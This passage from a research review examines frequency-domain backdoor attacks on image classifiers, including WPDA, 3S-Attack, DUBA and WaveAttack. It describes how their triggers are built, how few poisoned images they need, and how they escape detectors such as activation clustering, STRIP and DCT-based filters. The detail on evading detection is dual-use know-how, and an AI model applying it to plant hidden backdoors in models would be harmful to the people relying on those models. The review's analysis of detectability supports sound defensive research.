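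The trigger occupies a single band, so it is easy to remove once a defender suspects it. A Gaussian filter cut the success rate to 16.72% on CIFAR-10 and 7.92% on CIFAR-100, though it also lowered clean accuracy to 72.94% and 47.61%. A Wiener filter left the success rate at about 76%. A defender could instead set the HH band of every incoming image to zero. With the same wavelet and pixel pairing, this would delete the trigger and leave three quarters of the coefficients untouched. Xia and colleagues don't report trying it.

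### WPDA: two poisoned images in 50,000

Song, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *WPDA* to plant a backdoor with as few poisoned images as possible. (A different Song wrote *AS-FIBA*.) It uses wavelet packets, which split every band again at each round instead of only the coarse one. Two rounds give 16 regions, and three give 64.

For each group of four neighbouring regions, the attacker averages the coefficients over the whole training set and picks the region whose average is farthest from zero, always skipping the coarsest one. Song and colleagues reason that real content produces larger averages than noise, and that networks focus on these regions. But detail coefficients can be positive or negative, so strong edges in different pictures cancel in the average, leaving only consistent tendencies toward one sign, such as those produced by a bright sky above darker ground. The main text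 doesn't compare this method with choosing regions at random, so the choice may matter less than they suggest.

The attacker makes the trigger from the Hello Kitty cartoon by replacing all of its coefficients in each chosen region with their average, which leaves little of the cartoon. In training images, the attacker overwrites the chosen regions with these averages, multiplied by a strength of 6 on CIFAR-10. In test images, the attacker adds the averages to the existing content, with a strength of 6 to 8. As in FTrojan, Song and colleagues' attacker can only poison the data.

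| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training images | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| WPDA, PreAct-ResNet18 | 98.1% | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| WPDA, VGG19-BN | 77.5% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
| Best of seven other attacks, PreAct-ResNet18 | 12.4% | 1.3% | 4.1% |

The lead over the other attacks is very large, though some of those attacks may have been weaker than necessary. In these tests, BadNets reached only 74.73% on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned, well below what Tajalli and colleagues got with fewer poisoned images. The comparison does not include FTrojan. With only two poisoned images, the result could depend heavily on which two the attacker picks, and the tables don't show how much the result varies between training runs.

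Song and colleagues tested stealth against three detectors, none of which examines the image's spectrum. Activation clustering splits the network's internal features for each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. SCAn looks for classes whose features seem to come from two populations. When two of 50,000 images were poisoned, neither method could find so small a group, and STRIP also missed both images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, activation clustering found 497 of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but the three it missed were still enough to plant the backdoor.

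The DCT detector classifies each image separately, so a trigger is no harder to detect when few images carry it. If the detector worked as well on WPDA as on older triggers, where it flagged 98% of poisoned images and 2.3% of clean ones, it would flag both poisoned images 96% of the time.

The trigger would probably show up in a spectrum. Filling a wavelet region with one constant produces a pattern that repeats exactly across the image, every four pixels after two rounds of splitting. On a 32-pixel image, this pattern has DFT energy only at 0, 8 and 16 cycles, apart from edge effects. The trigger is therefore a faint, regular weave whose spectrum has a few sharp spikes, one of them near FTrojan's middle frequency. It is also grey, because the attacker averages over the colour channels. The training images carry a second mark because a quarter of their spectrum contains the constants instead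 of ordinary detail.

### 3S-Attack: frequencies chosen with a heat map

Yin and colleagues wanted their trigger to escape methods that examine the network's internal features. Unlike WaveAttack's attacker, theirs does not control the training. The attacker trains a substitute network on clean data, applies Grad-CAM to an image of the target class, and uses the resulting heat map to dim the parts of the image that the network ignores. The attacker then compares the DCT of the dimmed image with that of the original and keeps the frequencies that hardly change, on the theory that these carry the features the network uses. In each poisoned image, the attacker moves the coefficients at these frequencies towards their values in the target-class image. A cap on the change to each pixel removes any visible marks. The trigger typically occupies 1% to 5% of the spectrum.

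The attack succeeded on 89.29% of CIFAR-10 images and on 92% to 97% of images in four other data sets. Its PSNR ranged from 30.8 to 46.0 decibels. On CIFAR-10 it was 35.65 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about four levels on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

The evidence that the trigger is hard to detect in the spectrum comes from a detector trained on other triggers. It flagged 0.98% of the poisoned animal photographs and none of the clean ones, almost as poor a result as on traffic signs. The same detector flagged 99.98% of FIBA's traffic-sign images, far more than in Gao and colleagues' test, but Yin and colleagues used a much cruder version of FIBA, with a PSNR of 14.62 on that data set, compared with 30.17 for Gao and colleagues.

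Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger is not fully hidden in the network's features. Activation clustering identified the target class on both data sets they tested. Neural Cleanse also detected the backdoor on traffic signs, but on animal photographs the target class scored only 1.73, just above a clean class at 1.65.

### Whether a detector could learn to see these triggers

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Strength in training and attack | Evidence of stealth in the spectrum |
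|---|---|---|---|
| DUBA | Some training images | 0.4 and 0.6 | Pictures of the spectra; existing detector |
| WaveAttack | The whole training run | 1 and 100 | Existing detector |
| WPDA | Some training images | 6 and 8 (CIFAR-10, two poisoned images) | None |
| 3S-Attack | Some training images | The same | Pictures of the spectra; detector trained on other triggers |

None of the four papers describes in its main text a detector retrained on the attack itself. Zeng and colleagues retrained a detector on their smooth trigger, and its detection rate on traffic signs rose from 55% to 86%.

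As with LFBA, such a detector can exist, because the backdoored network itself separates triggered from clean images almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 with DUBA's backdoor assigns the target label to 99.98% of triggered images. Its clean accuracy is 91.55%, so if its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it assigns the target label to only about 0.9% of clean images from other classes. An attacker can match the averaged heatmap or the DFT amplitudes of clean images, but a trigger that matched clean images in every respect wouldn't work.

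This argument applies to images at attack strength. The weaker images in the training set can be much harder to tell from clean ones, because the network learns from many of them at once while a detector has to classify each one separately. In WaveAttack, even the classifier is trained on the same trigger with two kinds of label. Using two strengths therefore protects the data set from inspection, but the images that the attacker later submits still contain the stronger trigger.

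A defender can easily produce training examples for a detector by following the published methods. Whether the detector would recognise a trigger built from another picture probably depends on the attack. DUBA worked with four different trigger pictures, and its shortfall in amplitude should appear with all of them, though it may be too small to detect in a single image. WPDA's pattern repeats every four pixels whichever cartoon the attacker uses. WaveAttack's residual is always in the HH band, although each newly trained generator produces a different residual. A detector would probably have the most trouble generalising to new 3S-Attack triggers, because a new target image gives a new set of frequencies. Yin and colleagues attribute the detector's failure to the difference between their trigger and the ones it had trained on, so it is unclear how well the detector would do after training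 on theirs.
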